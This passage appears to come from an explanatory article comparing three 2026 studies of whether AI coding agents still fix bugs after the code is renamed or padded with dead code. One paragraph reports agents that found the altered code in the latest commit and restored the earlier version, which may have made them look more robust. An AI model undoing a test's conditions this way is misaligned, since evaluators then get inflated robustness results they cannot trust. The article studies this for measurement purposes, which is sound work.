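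Chen and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to memorization. In a separate test, every model recalled details that weren't in the prompt for more than 65% of the bugs. But the new names were also less informative. For example, a class called `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, which would mislead even a programmer who had never seen the project.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 bugs that appeared after its release. The model fixed 19 of them both before and after the changes. If uninformative names were the main problem, it should have fixed fewer after the changes. But the sample is too small to rule out that explanation, because a relative loss as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five bugs.

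*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller declines. The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs on 54 bugs from two benchmarks, for 16 combinations of model, program and benchmark. Each altered version of a bug had three changes chosen at random from a list of 14, such as swapping branches, renaming local variables and inserting dead code. Each agent made 20 attempts at the original bug and one at each of 20 altered versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between attempts.

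The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, by at most 6.7 percentage points. Six of the declines were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would usually produce none or one. No model was consistently the most robust. On the same bugs, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one agent program and 5.5 in the other. Three bugs accounted for about two-thirds of the largest decline, so an average can hide a few severe failures.

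Some agents noticed the changes. One looked through the project's history, found that the odd code had arrived in the latest commit and restored the earlier version. Agents often did this when a project contained too much dead code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the amount. A human reviewer might do the same, but it means the agents were sometimes working on the original code, which may have made them look more robust.

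The third study found no clear decline. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten attempts at each version of a task. The average score changed by −0.3 to +2.6 points, and no paired comparison was significant. In a stricter test for equivalence, 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex stayed within 2.5 points of the original score. Scores on the remaining tasks varied too much between attempts to tell whether they did.

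Two features of this experiment probably made a decline less likely. Drăgoi had a language model choose new names that fitted the code, so renaming removed familiar wording but kept most of the meaning. Drăgoi also scored each repair by the share of tests it passed, so a faulty repair could still score highly, while the other two studies counted a bug as fixed only if every required test passed.

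Agents often kept their success rates up by doing more work. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, successful attempts on SWE-bench Verified bugs cost between 4% and 23% more after the changes. In Chen and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project, and one agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same repair. A safety classifier that reads a file once and answers immediately can't compensate this way.
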